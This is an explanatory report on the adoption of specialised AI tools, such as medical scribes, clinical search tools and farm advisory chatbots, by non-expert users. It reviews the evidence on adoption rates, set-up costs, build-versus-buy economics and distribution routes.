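# How Specialised AI Tools Reach Non-Expert Users, and Who Benefits: The Adoption Evidence

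## Specialised AI tools, their users and the meaning of adoption

Specialised AI tools are products that apply artificial intelligence to one profession, task or problem, such as drafting a doctor's notes, researching a legal question or closing a small firm's books. The software industry calls them "vertical AI". Many run on the same kind of large language model as chatbots like ChatGPT, so a worker can often use either a specialised tool or a chatbot for the same job.

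An AI scribe is a specialised tool that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies a scribe called Abridge at an American network of six hospitals. The doctor starts a recording on a phone and talks with the patient as usual. Abridge transcribes the audio, picks out the clinical content and arranges it under the headings of a medical note. It also uses earlier notes and diagnoses from the patient's file. The doctor reads the draft beside the transcript, corrects it and signs it into the record.

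The same doctor could open ChatGPT and paste something in. Swedish doctors described doing this to Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), who surveyed 357 of them in the winter of 2023–24. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with the identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Another had ChatGPT turn complicated radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. They mostly used personal accounts on their own devices, and no employer had bought or approved the software. Nothing connected it to the patient's record either, so the doctor had to decide what to paste in, how to ask and where to put the answer. (The survey admitted only doctors who already used AI, so it gives no idea how common the habit was.)

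General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, are chatbots or agents meant for any task. The line between them and specialised tools is more commercial than technical. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) counted a platform as medical if its maker sells it explicitly for clinical decisions and grounds its answers in medical sources. By that rule OpenEvidence is a specialised tool. It answers typed questions much as a chatbot does, but searches medical journals to do so. At the Atlanta hospital surveyed, which had endorsed no AI tool, 28 of 54 respondents named OpenEvidence and 4 named ChatGPT. The questionnaire took only one answer, so a doctor who used both was counted as using only one.

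"Non-expert user" also has two senses. A person may lack skill in AI, as most doctors do. In a survey of British general practitioners (family doctors), a quarter used generative AI in clinical practice and 95% reported no formal training, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). Or a person may lack training in the profession whose work the tool does, like a tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease. Companies have such users too. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for employers, and found that legal, regulatory, financial and tax tasks made up a larger share of executives' use than of other employees'. Some of those executives are presumably lawyers or finance chiefs, but many probably are not.

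The difference matters most when the software makes a mistake. A doctor who was in the room can check a drafted note against memory and the transcript, but the tenant has nothing to check the answer against.

### From access to reorganised work

Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion. It happens in steps: a tool exists, people get access to it, they use it, they use it often, and they reorganise their work around it. The hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied went through these steps more or less in order. The tool, Abridge, had existed since 2018. The network then made its doctors eligible for it in batches. Over half of them produced a first AI-drafted note within a month of becoming eligible, and nearly all had done so within fourteen months. During the first year they made steadily more notes and recorded more audio for each. They spent less time writing notes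 and used some of the time saved for five or six extra visits a month. This was a fairly mild reorganisation, since the visits themselves went on much as before.

"Adoption" can mean any of these steps, and the adoption rate depends heavily on which one a researcher picks. In this one network, take-up was nearly universal, but doctors were active users in 71% of the months observed and kept the AI-drafted note in only 29% of recorded sessions.

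Adoption figures in other studies also depend on the definition used. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 general practitioners and found that 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one in the past. Adoption was therefore 40% or 63%, depending on whether past users count, and current users ran their scribes in anything from 5% to 100% of consultations. In the United States, Rotenstein and colleagues counted 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions as adopters of AI scribes, as HealthDay (2026) reported. Only 32% of those adopters used the scribe in more than half of their visits, according to RheumNow, and therefore only about 7% of all the clinicians did.

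An adoption rate usually means the share of firms or people who report using AI within a stated period. It gives little information about depth of use, meaning how often adopters use AI, for how many tasks and in how many parts of the business. More than 80% of American doctors use AI professionally, but only 39% use it for the most common purpose, summarising research and standards of care, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

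The steps can also happen out of order, because workers do not always wait for an employer to provide access. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) reports a poll of about 2,100 British GPs in which 13% used AI tools supplied by their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves and 4% used both. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to show that, across American industry, workers use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it in their own tasks. Accurate counts of firms adopting AI and of workers using it can therefore differ.

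### Why access alone changes little

Economists have an explanation for why the later steps take so long, and it predates generative AI. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992; journal version 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, drive growth across whole economies. They defined these technologies by three features. Many industries can use them, and they keep improving for a long time. The third feature, which they called "innovational complementarities", is that each improvement makes it more profitable for the industries using the technology to invent things of their own, and those inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology further. Most of their argument depends on this third feature.

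Electric motors are their clearest case. They supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80% by 1930. They made power cheaper and also allowed a new factory layout. A steam-driven factory sent power from one engine through shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach. Small motors let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, but somebody had to think of that layout and then rebuild the factory. Bresnahan told Stanford News that the best uses of computers would take even longer to work out, because white-collar work varies more between organisations than manufacturing does.

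Makers and users of a general technology also face a coordination problem. The maker collects only part of the value of a better version because users keep the rest, and a user who invents a good application cannot charge the maker for the extra demand it creates. Each side also finds it hard to predict what the other will do next. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the two deal only at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late".

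Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested how much adoption depends on users. In the late 1980s, networks of small computers began to rival the mainframes that ran payrolls, reservations and bank accounts, and technologists expected a quick switch. On one theory, the organisations with the most complicated systems should have moved first, because the old machines frustrated them most; on another, they should have moved last, because they had the most to rebuild. Bresnahan and Greenstein took 12,545 computing sites that ran a mainframe in 1989 and followed them through 1994. Their evidence favoured the second theory. Complex and home-grown applications made the switch costlier, and commercial software could not easily reduce that cost. They rejected two popular explanations for the slow switch, that sellers such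 as IBM had locked their customers in and that computer departments had obstructed change.

The study called the users' share of the work "co-invention", which included writing new programs, redefining jobs and sometimes changing relations with suppliers. Hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's budget, which suggests how much else a computer system requires. For an AI tool, the equivalent is the one-time set-up work of learning the tool, connecting data, designing checks and changing routines. The study is limited because its sample left out sites founded in the 1990s that never owned a mainframe, and a new organisation with nothing to rebuild may move much faster.

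Co-invention can also delay the gains from a new technology. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg modelled growth driven by successive general-purpose technologies. Growth in their model comes in cycles, in which output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while firms invest in the complementary inputs the new technology needs, and grow faster only afterwards.

Generative AI seems to fit this account in part. Chatterji and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, found that organisations which had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating roughly four times as much text with it by March 2026. The American public companies that bought it also tended to have already spent heavily on organisation and research. The researchers wrote that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", but more text is weak evidence of reorganised work,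 which their records do not measure. Use also accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which looks more like the result of a change in the product or its surroundings than of slow learning inside firms.

The Abridge case is harder to square with the theory, because take-up was fast and measured output rose within months. Aslim and colleagues concluded that few barriers remain when a tool relieves a burden that professionals already complain about. Another reading, closer to Bresnahan and Greenstein, is that the vendor had already done most of the co-invention. It had built the note format, the error checks and the link to the hospital's record system, so doctors had little left to work out. A general assistant leaves nearly all of that work to its user. If this reading is right, specialised tools should spread fastest where thousands of people need almost the same thing,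 as with clinical notes, and slowest where each firm works differently.

### Who can gain, and how researchers measure it

Even a tool that people use heavily does not benefit everyone involved. With a scribe, the user is the doctor, who may write fewer notes and finish the day less tired, while the employer may be able to bill for more. The University of California, San Francisco, reported that its doctors who took up a scribe produced 5.8% more billable work, and Advisory Board (2026) put the extra income at roughly $3,000 per doctor per year. How much of that income reaches the doctor depends on the contract, which in American health systems typically combines a base salary with a bonus for billed output.

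The customer's position is more complicated in medicine, because the patient receives the service and an insurer often pays for it. The patient may get a more attentive doctor while the insurer may get a larger bill. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all accept in private that scribes raise coding intensity, the level at which medical visits are billed. Aslim and colleagues disagree about the cause, arguing that the notes now capture complex care that doctors really delivered. The cause affects whether the higher payments are deserved, but the insurer pays more either way.

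The vendor earns its fees as long as hospitals keep buying, regardless of who else benefits. Adoption can also leave some parties worse off. When networks of small computers arrived, mainframe sellers' sales, profits and market value fell steeply, well before most of their customers had finished switching. Firms that are slow to adopt may lose ground too. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that generative AI could widen the gaps between firms, because large companies with more accumulated know-how are adopting it first.

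Users' own reports of whether they have gained are unreliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 doctors with AI scribes, in which 86.5% believed they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions bore no overall relation to the measured change. Comparing users with non-users is not much better, since the two groups differ to begin with. Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026) reports that in the British survey of scribes, men, doctors who train other doctors and those who worked more sessions a week were more likely to be users. Researchers have two main ways of dealing with this problem.

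A randomised trial assigns a tool by chance, so the groups with and without it should be alike on average, and any later gap measures the tool's effect. In one such trial, included in the review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual.

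Difference-in-differences compares the change among people who got a tool with the change over the same period among people who had not yet got it, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Aslim and colleagues could use this method because the hospital network gave doctors access at different times and did not tell them the exact date in advance, so the doctors had little chance to change their habits beforehand.

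## How a general model is turned into a tool for one job

Doctors could use Abridge without knowing anything about language models because the company had already adapted one to their job. Aslim and colleagues describe in detail how the product turns a recording into a note in the patient's file.

### From the recording to the patient's file

The doctor records the visit on a phone or through a web browser. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a word-for-word transcript, which the doctor can read but not change. Engineers usually judge such software by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. On Abridge's own benchmark of medical conversations, its software had a word error rate of 12.7%, compared with 16.6% for Google's medical speech software and 17.1% for Amazon's. Abridge's software recognised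 97.0% of medical terms, the words a doctor cares about most, and Google's recognised 96.4%. Abridge's lead was widest on the names of new drugs.

A second system drafts the note from the transcript and the patient's file, under headings for the history of the illness, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan. Language models sometimes write things that nobody said, so Abridge added an automatic check of the draft against the transcript. The checking model, trained on more than 50,000 examples, grades each doubtful claim by how well the transcript supports it, from a reasonable inference to a contradiction, and by how much harm the claim could do if it stayed in. Another program then rewrites the claim, deletes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. Abridge reports that the check catches 97% of unsupported claims, against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is again the vendor's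 own test, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A hospital also cannot work out from the percentage alone how many unsupported claims still reach the doctor, because that depends on how many the drafts contained to begin with.

The doctor can highlight any passage in the draft and see the part of the conversation it is based on. At the hospital network in the study, this works for only 30 days, because the recording and transcript are not kept longer. Doctors left 80% to 90% of the drafted text unchanged. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it covers only the drafts they decided to keep, and a hurried doctor may leave a mistake in place.

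The finished note then has to get into the patient's record. In one version of Abridge, text shortcuts push each section into the matching field. The other version runs inside Epic, the record system that many large American hospitals use, and puts the draft directly in the patient's file.

Abridge also has to maintain all this. Its models do not learn automatically from doctors' corrections. Staff adjust the prompts by hand, licensed clinicians compare notes from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and a small group of trained users tries the new version before everyone else gets it.

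Independent tests of scribes are less favourable than the vendor's figures, although they measure different things. In a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 scribes and a group of human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Some recordings were deliberately made difficult with accented speech, background noise or masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, HealthDay reported. The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). However, the raters scored the scribes' unedited notes, which a doctor would correct in a clinic. In the randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues, where doctors used two scribes in their ordinary work, both products still made clinically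 significant errors, according to Xi's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (2026).

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. All six scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out. An automatic search for unsupported claims will not find a missing symptom, and the doctor cannot highlight a sentence that is missing from the note. To catch the omission, someone has to remember the symptom or read the whole transcript.

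### What the user no longer has to supply

A specialised tool generally supplies the prompt, the context, the format and a means of checking, most of which doctors have to provide themselves when they paste a case into ChatGPT. None of this requires a new model. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, on GPT-4o without training the model further, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

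Non-experts can struggle to improve a prompt, even though it looks like the easiest of these to supply because anyone can type a request in plain English. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. Participants made ad hoc changes instead of testing systematically. They tended to assume that a wording change that worked once would always work, and they dropped changes that failed once. They also carried over habits from instructing other people, which did not suit the model.

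That model was much weaker than today's assistants, which handle vague requests far better. But part of the problem was the users' understanding, which a better model does not automatically fix. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), sixteen people asked an AI assistant for help with software. Only two broke the task into steps and got the answer they wanted. One participant thought the assistant worked like a search engine, and some thought the prompting advice was unnecessary because rewording their own requests was faster. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, still describes it as a skill that can challenge experienced users, partly because a slight rewording can change the answer.

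*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes adapting an AI scribe to ward rounds where several professions speak. The prompt strongly affected the quality of the notes, but the same prompt gave different results with different models. A vendor that switches models may therefore have to rework its prompts, and a prompt borrowed from a colleague may work less well with a different model.

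Context is harder to supply than a prompt, because the user needs both access to the data and the judgement to choose from it. Checking the output is the hardest part for someone without training in the relevant profession, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease.

### When a tool is worth its set-up cost

Whether a firm should build a tool, buy one or do without depends largely on how many times it will use it. Suppose a firm produces n documents a month. The tool saves work worth b on each document, and checking the result costs c. The firm pays a monthly price p and a one-time set-up cost F, which it spreads over T months. Adopting the tool pays if

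n(b − c) > p + F/T

The left side grows with the number of documents and F/T does not, which is the main reason that size matters.

In an invented example, a two-person practice writes 100 documents a month, saves $5 on each and spends $2 checking it, so it gains $300 a month before paying for the tool. Building its own tool costs $12,000, or $500 a month over two years, which leaves the practice $200 a month worse off. A bought tool costs $600 to set up and $150 a month, which leaves it $125 a month better off when the setup cost is spread over the same two years. A firm of 100 people writing at the same rate would produce 5,000 documents a month. If the vendor charges by the user, as scribe vendors often do, the firm would pay $7,500 a month.

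| | Gain before costs | Price | Set-up per month | Net gain per month | Net gain per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small practice builds | $300 | $0 | $500 | −$200 | −$2.00 |
| Small practice buys | $300 | $150 | $25 | $125 | $1.25 |
| Large firm builds | $15,000 | $0 | $500 | $14,500 | $2.90 |
| Large firm buys | $15,000 | $7,500 | $25 | $7,475 | $1.50 |

At these prices, building a tool covers its cost at about 167 documents a month and yields a larger net gain than buying one above about 317. Buying turns the small practice's loss into a gain, but the large firm still gains more per document whether it builds or buys. The example understates the large firm's costs, since a system for 100 people would cost more than one for two, and someone would have to maintain it. Even if building cost ten times as much, the large firm would have a net gain of $10,000 a month, or $2.00 a document.

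Commercial scribes cost between $99 and more than $600 per doctor per month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, which describes a free alternative. At the hospital network that used Abridge, family doctors and general internists eventually wrote 80 to 100 notes a month with the scribe, while other specialists wrote 20 to 25. At $99 a month, each note would cost a little over $1 for the first group and more than $4 for the second. At $600, it would cost roughly $7 and $27. A scribe can therefore be worth buying for one department but not another, even when the notes are equally good.

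### Whether specialised tools will last

The $12,000 figure is the most likely to be out of date. If a general assistant can do the set-up itself, F falls for everyone and vendors of specialised tools have less to sell.

AI companies are trying to supply the prompt, context and format for a job along with a general assistant. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* announced a package that links the company's assistant, Claude, to accounting, payment, marketing and office software. It comes with 15 ready-made workflows, including one that compares the books with incoming payments, flags mismatches and prepares a file for the accountant. Each task has its own stored instructions, which Anthropic calls a skill, so a user's request "only has to be a few words", according to Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin*. A set-up skill asks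 the owner about the business and saves the answers for the other skills to use. Claude shows the owner its work to check before it sends, posts or pays anything.

OpenAI made a similar move in medicine in April 2026, when it released ChatGPT for Clinicians, free to verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. The tool searches medical literature and lets users save templates for routine jobs such as referral letters (Quartz, 2026).

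Some evidence suggests that a general assistant is good enough once a professional has edited its work. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* compared therapists' notes written with a custom model and with Microsoft Copilot. After editing, the two sets scored about the same, except that the custom model's notes were more concise. Therapists complained of "fluff" in the Copilot drafts. This is a modest advantage to weigh against the cost of building a model.

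Vendors that build specialised tools on a general model may have to compete with the company that supplies it. Anthropic had introduced 13 industry-specific tools by June 2026 and no longer always warned the customers it was about to compete with, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). Many of those customers build their products on Anthropic's models. Jamie Maguire, a developer, built an AI agent that answered questions about a documentation site, but its use fell because people asked general models instead. In *AI Is Cannibalising SaaS* (2026), Maguire considered two ways to rescue the product and decided that Microsoft or the AI companies already covered both. This is one person's experience, with a product that mostly answered questions about public information. Vendors also face competition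 from their own customers. *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) points out that coding agents make it cheaper for firms to build software than to buy it.

The AI companies have a strong reason to keep going. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the leading models are so alike, and so easy to swap, that competition will push the price of using them towards the cost of running them. Profits will then have to come from products that customers find harder to leave. But they also argue that the business data such products need usually sits in established systems, such as those of Salesforce and SAP, that are largely closed to the AI companies. They add that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed, and that Claude's plugins so far offer too little to keep customers from leaving.

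Abridge has kept growing since Aslim and colleagues described it, when it had more than 150 health systems as customers. In August 2026 it began offering more than 300 health systems an agent connected to patients' files, according to Pennic's *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (2026). A month later it won a place on a $775.7 million contract to supply scribes to the veterans' health system, as Pennic's *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (2026) reported. That sum is the value of the whole contract, not Abridge's share. Free access to ChatGPT did not stop either development, though a few months is a short test and hospitals are slow to change suppliers.

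Beliūnas (2026), in *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow*, expects products to survive if they run regulated work with many steps and hold their customers' records or answer for the results. Maguire similarly found that private data and compliance requirements were among the few things that still protected a product. Neither offers systematic evidence, but the formula suggests why checking could decide whether a specialised tool is worth buying. Suppose the small practice could set up a general assistant for the same $600 and pay only $40 a month. It would be $235 ahead, against $125 with the specialised tool. If the general assistant's documents took longer to verify, so that checking cost $3.10 each instead of $2, that advantage would disappear. Links from each sentence to its source are worth money because they make checking faster, but a general assistant could offer them too.

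Liability is a weaker argument for specialised tools than it sounds. Anthropic tells small-business owners that decisions such as what to sign remain theirs and their professionals' to make, but a doctor who uses Abridge also signs the note and takes responsibility for it. A specialised vendor may give a hospital better evidence for an audit, which a regulated firm may insist on, but the vendor can do so without taking the blame for a mistake. A vendor that did accept liability would offer something general assistants do not.

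Access to data looks like the strongest protection against competitors, but it may protect the company that holds the records rather than the start-up that makes the tool. Epic, which already holds the patient records, launched its own AI scribe in February 2026. MedCity News (2026) observed that a hospital that can get a scribe from its record supplier needs a good reason to buy another, and named Abridge among the start-ups affected. The most convenient version of Abridge runs inside Epic's software, so it depends on a competitor for access to the record.

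Buyers have to choose a tool before anyone knows how soon it will be obsolete, and that uncertainty is a cost. If the small practice expects its tool to last one year instead of two, the loss from building grows from $200 to $700 a month, while the gain from buying falls only from $125 to $100. A firm with few documents therefore has good reason to rent a tool that is cheap to set up and easy to abandon.

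## The routes by which tools reach their users

The owner of a small practice can choose an AI tool, pay for it and use it, but many people who use AI at work make only some of those decisions. Their employer may buy the tool, or the supplier of their accounting or record-keeping software may add AI to it. They may open an account themselves, sometimes without telling anyone. A government, charity or phone company may offer a tool free, as several have done for farmers. The route matters because each depends on something some people lack.

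| Route | Who decides | Who pays | How fast | Who tends to miss out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer buys | Managers | Employer | Months, often about a year | Staff without a licence |
| Add-on to existing software | Software supplier, then its customer | Customer, through the subscription or an extra fee | Fast once the supplier releases it | Firms with other software, or none |
| Own account | The individual | The individual, or nobody if the tool is free | Minutes | People whose work needs data held in company systems |
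| Public body, charity or platform | The provider | Taxpayers, donors or the platform | One season for text messages, over a year for a new chatbot | People without a phone, mobile data or enough schooling |

### When the employer buys

For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers phoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees in early 2025. DSIT is the British government's science and technology department. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 71% said they had considered it for about a year first. The true wait may be shorter, because respondents rounded to the nearest year and the shortest published answer was one year. A firm that decided in three months was probably counted in the same group.

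Larger companies seem to take longer to move from a pilot to full use. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer, while the best mid-sized firms took about 90 days. The comparison favours the mid-sized firms because it sets their top performers against large companies in general.

Employers rarely buy an AI tool for all their staff. In the DSIT survey, an average of 30% of staff used AI at the firms that had adopted it. Some of the rest had no use for it, but per-user pricing also gives employers a reason to limit access, as when they withhold AI scribes from doctors who write few notes.

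The people who choose a tool may also pick one that doesn't suit its users. Challapally and colleagues interviewed a corporate lawyer whose organisation had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool. She kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because the purchased tool gave rigid summaries, whereas she could steer ChatGPT until she got what she wanted.

### Do bought tools succeed more often than home-built ones?

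Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops a protocol for connecting AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide* in July 2025. The report became famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Challapally and colleagues also wrote, in a much-repeated comparison, that tools bought through outside partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, against about 33% for tools built in-house.

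The study used interviews with people at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. An article in Fortune (2025) that helped spread the findings instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

A specialised tool counted as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, but nobody measured the improvement. The comparison of buying with building uses "deployment" instead of "successful implementation", and the organisations did not all mean the same thing by success.

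A more basic problem with the 67% is that a success rate requires a count of attempts, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise data on how many projects of each kind the organisations had started. Their table lists nearly the same figures, 66% and 33%, under "% of Deployments", which would make them shares of all the tools deployed, not chances of success. Because the researchers saw more in-house projects than purchases, this reading would favour buying even more strongly, but it is impossible to work out by how much.

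The figures are also inconsistent with the rest of the study. Its chart for specialised tools shows 20% of organisations reaching a pilot and 5% reaching a successful implementation, or a quarter of those that ran a pilot. If two-thirds of bought pilots and one-third of home-built pilots had succeeded, the combined rate would have been at least a third. Either "deployment" was an easier standard to meet than "implementation", or the numbers describe different groups.

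The comparison is also uneven, because the 67% covers partnerships that supplied customised tools able to learn from feedback, whereas the 33% covers in-house tools in general. The sample is small too. If the 52 organisations were split evenly, with one project each, the true gap could be anywhere from under 10 points to about 60 because of sampling error alone. Challapally and colleagues concede that organisations that buy tools may simply be better at procurement or less inclined to take risks. They also recommend NANDA's protocol as part of the remedy, so they have an interest in the diagnosis.

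Buying may still be better for most firms because it spares them much of the set-up cost, but the 67% figure adds very little support for that view.

### When AI arrives inside existing software

Some firms get AI tools without looking for them, through software they already use. Their accounting package may suggest a category for each expense, or the system that runs their online shop may offer to draft product descriptions. Hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software can get an AI scribe from Epic. The data is already in the system and the customer already has a contract, which removes much of the set-up cost.

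Buyers often prefer to get AI through their existing suppliers. A head of procurement at a global consumer-goods company told Challapally and colleagues that the company would rather wait for its established outsourcing partner to add AI than switch to an unknown vendor. Customers who do this get the tool only when the supplier is ready, and they may settle for a weaker product because it is already available to them.

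The add-on route seems less common than its convenience suggests. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those that used AI, 21% had AI tools integrated into their existing systems. The share was 57% among large businesses and 18% among sole traders. Some owners may not recognise a feature in their accounting software as AI, so the true figures could be higher. Add-ons are not always specialised tools, since the survey's examples included Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, inside Word and Excel.

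Firms that don't use the dominant software systems can't get the AI features built into those systems, and these firms tend to be small. Enterprise resource planning software, which runs a company's accounts, stock and orders in one system, is a natural place for such features. In the EU, 41% of small firms used it in 2025, compared with 89% of large ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. For software that analyses business data, the figures were 11% and 69%.

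### When people start on their own

An individual can open an account with a general assistant in minutes, often for free. Challapally and colleagues found workers regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed, but only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The industry calls this "shadow AI". The 90% is a share of companies, although the study's own chart mislabels it as a share of employees. A company counts even if only a few of its staff use a personal tool.

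Using a personal account does not necessarily break an employer's rules, because some employers have no rules on AI. In a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 17% of businesses that used AI had no policy on it. Businesses that do have a policy may still know little about how their staff use AI. DSIT interviewed the person in charge of technology at each business, and acknowledges that its survey therefore cannot detect shadow AI.

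People who adopt AI tools on their own mostly use general assistants, because many specialised tools are sold to organisations and need a connection to those organisations' data. In medicine, OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians are exceptions, since doctors can start using them without going through their hospital.

Workers who start using a tool on their own do best with tasks that need little company data. The lawyer who preferred ChatGPT for first drafts did not want it for sensitive contracts, because it did not remember her clients' preferences and she had to explain the context each time. General assistants have since become better at remembering, but a personal account still has no access to the firm's files unless somebody connects it. A worker who pastes those files in without checking the settings may allow the provider to train AI models on them. In the UK government's survey,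 73% of businesses that handled digital data said they would be uncomfortable with outside companies using it that way.

Unofficial use can lead to official use. Challapally and colleagues found that many of the strongest company deployments began with employees who had experimented with ChatGPT or Claude and then argued for an approved tool. This depends on employees speaking up, but a worker who saves an hour a day with a forbidden tool has good reason to keep quiet, and coworkers then learn nothing from it.

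For sole traders, opening a personal account is nearly the same as buying for the firm. They need nobody's permission, but they have no IT department to choose a tool, connect it or notice when it goes wrong. In the UK government's survey, 40% of sole traders that handled digital data used AI, compared with 82% of large businesses. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026), a study of nearly 700 British firms, found that sole traders and firms with fewer than ten staff were far more likely than larger firms to have no plans for AI.

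### When a public body, charity or platform supplies the tool

Smallholder farmers have no employer to buy software for them, and few have business software to which a supplier could add AI. Public advisers, known as extension agents, are supposed to help, but India has fewer than one for every 750 farmers and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes five AI advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Teams of charities and companies built them between late 2023 and early 2025, in a programme funded by the Gates Foundation and run by the German development agency GIZ. One team included the farming platform of Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company.

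Collis and colleagues follow one call through the system. A bean farmer in Kenya phones and asks in Swahili when she should plant. Software transcribes her question, translates it into English, identifies that the answer depends on the weather and fetches a forecast. A language model combines the forecast with planting advice from a curated library. The software then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after she asked. She doesn't need a smartphone, AI skills or training in agronomy to use it.

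A survey of more than 800 chatbot users found high satisfaction, but a third said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. Among those who had not acted on the advice, half blamed a lack of money or of supplies such as seed and fertiliser, which the chatbot could recommend but not help them buy. Users were also better educated than most smallholders, and 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification.

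The most detailed evaluation covers Farmer.Chat, a free app from the charity Digital Green. It has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) is based on phone interviews with 450 Kenyan farmers chosen at random from a list of people who had used the app at least once since January. The interviewers could see each farmer's last three questions but not the app's answers. They asked what the farmer had done as a result, and analysts later compared those actions with the app's advice.

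About two-thirds of the farmers reported acting on a recent answer. In 49% of those cases the action completely or partly matched the advice, so only about a third of the farmers interviewed acted roughly as the app had recommended. A much larger share, 96%, said the app had improved the way they farmed, though that question covered all their use and not just their last three questions. The study had no comparison group, so some farmers may have done the same without the app. One man said he confirmed recommendations with a local farm-supply shop before applying them. This is sensible, but an evaluation of the app alone cannot separate the shop's effect from the app's.

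A randomised trial registered by Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, should give a better answer, but it runs until March 2027. It covers 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get help installing Farmer.Chat. For now, the strongest evidence concerns an advisory service that was not presented as an AI tool. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomised its introduction among 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha and found a modest increase in yields. The gains came mainly in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop losses fell by up to 21%. Good advice by phone can therefore raise output, but it is still unknown whether a chatbot's advice is as good.

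Governments can move much faster if they only send information. India distributed AI weather forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025 for less than half a cent each, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). The messages therefore cost under $190,000 in total, excluding the cost of producing the forecasts. The farmers received the forecasts by text and could not ask questions. Arun Shanker, a plant scientist at an Indian government institute, argued in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that the messages should also cover soil moisture, heat stress and the crop's stage of growth.

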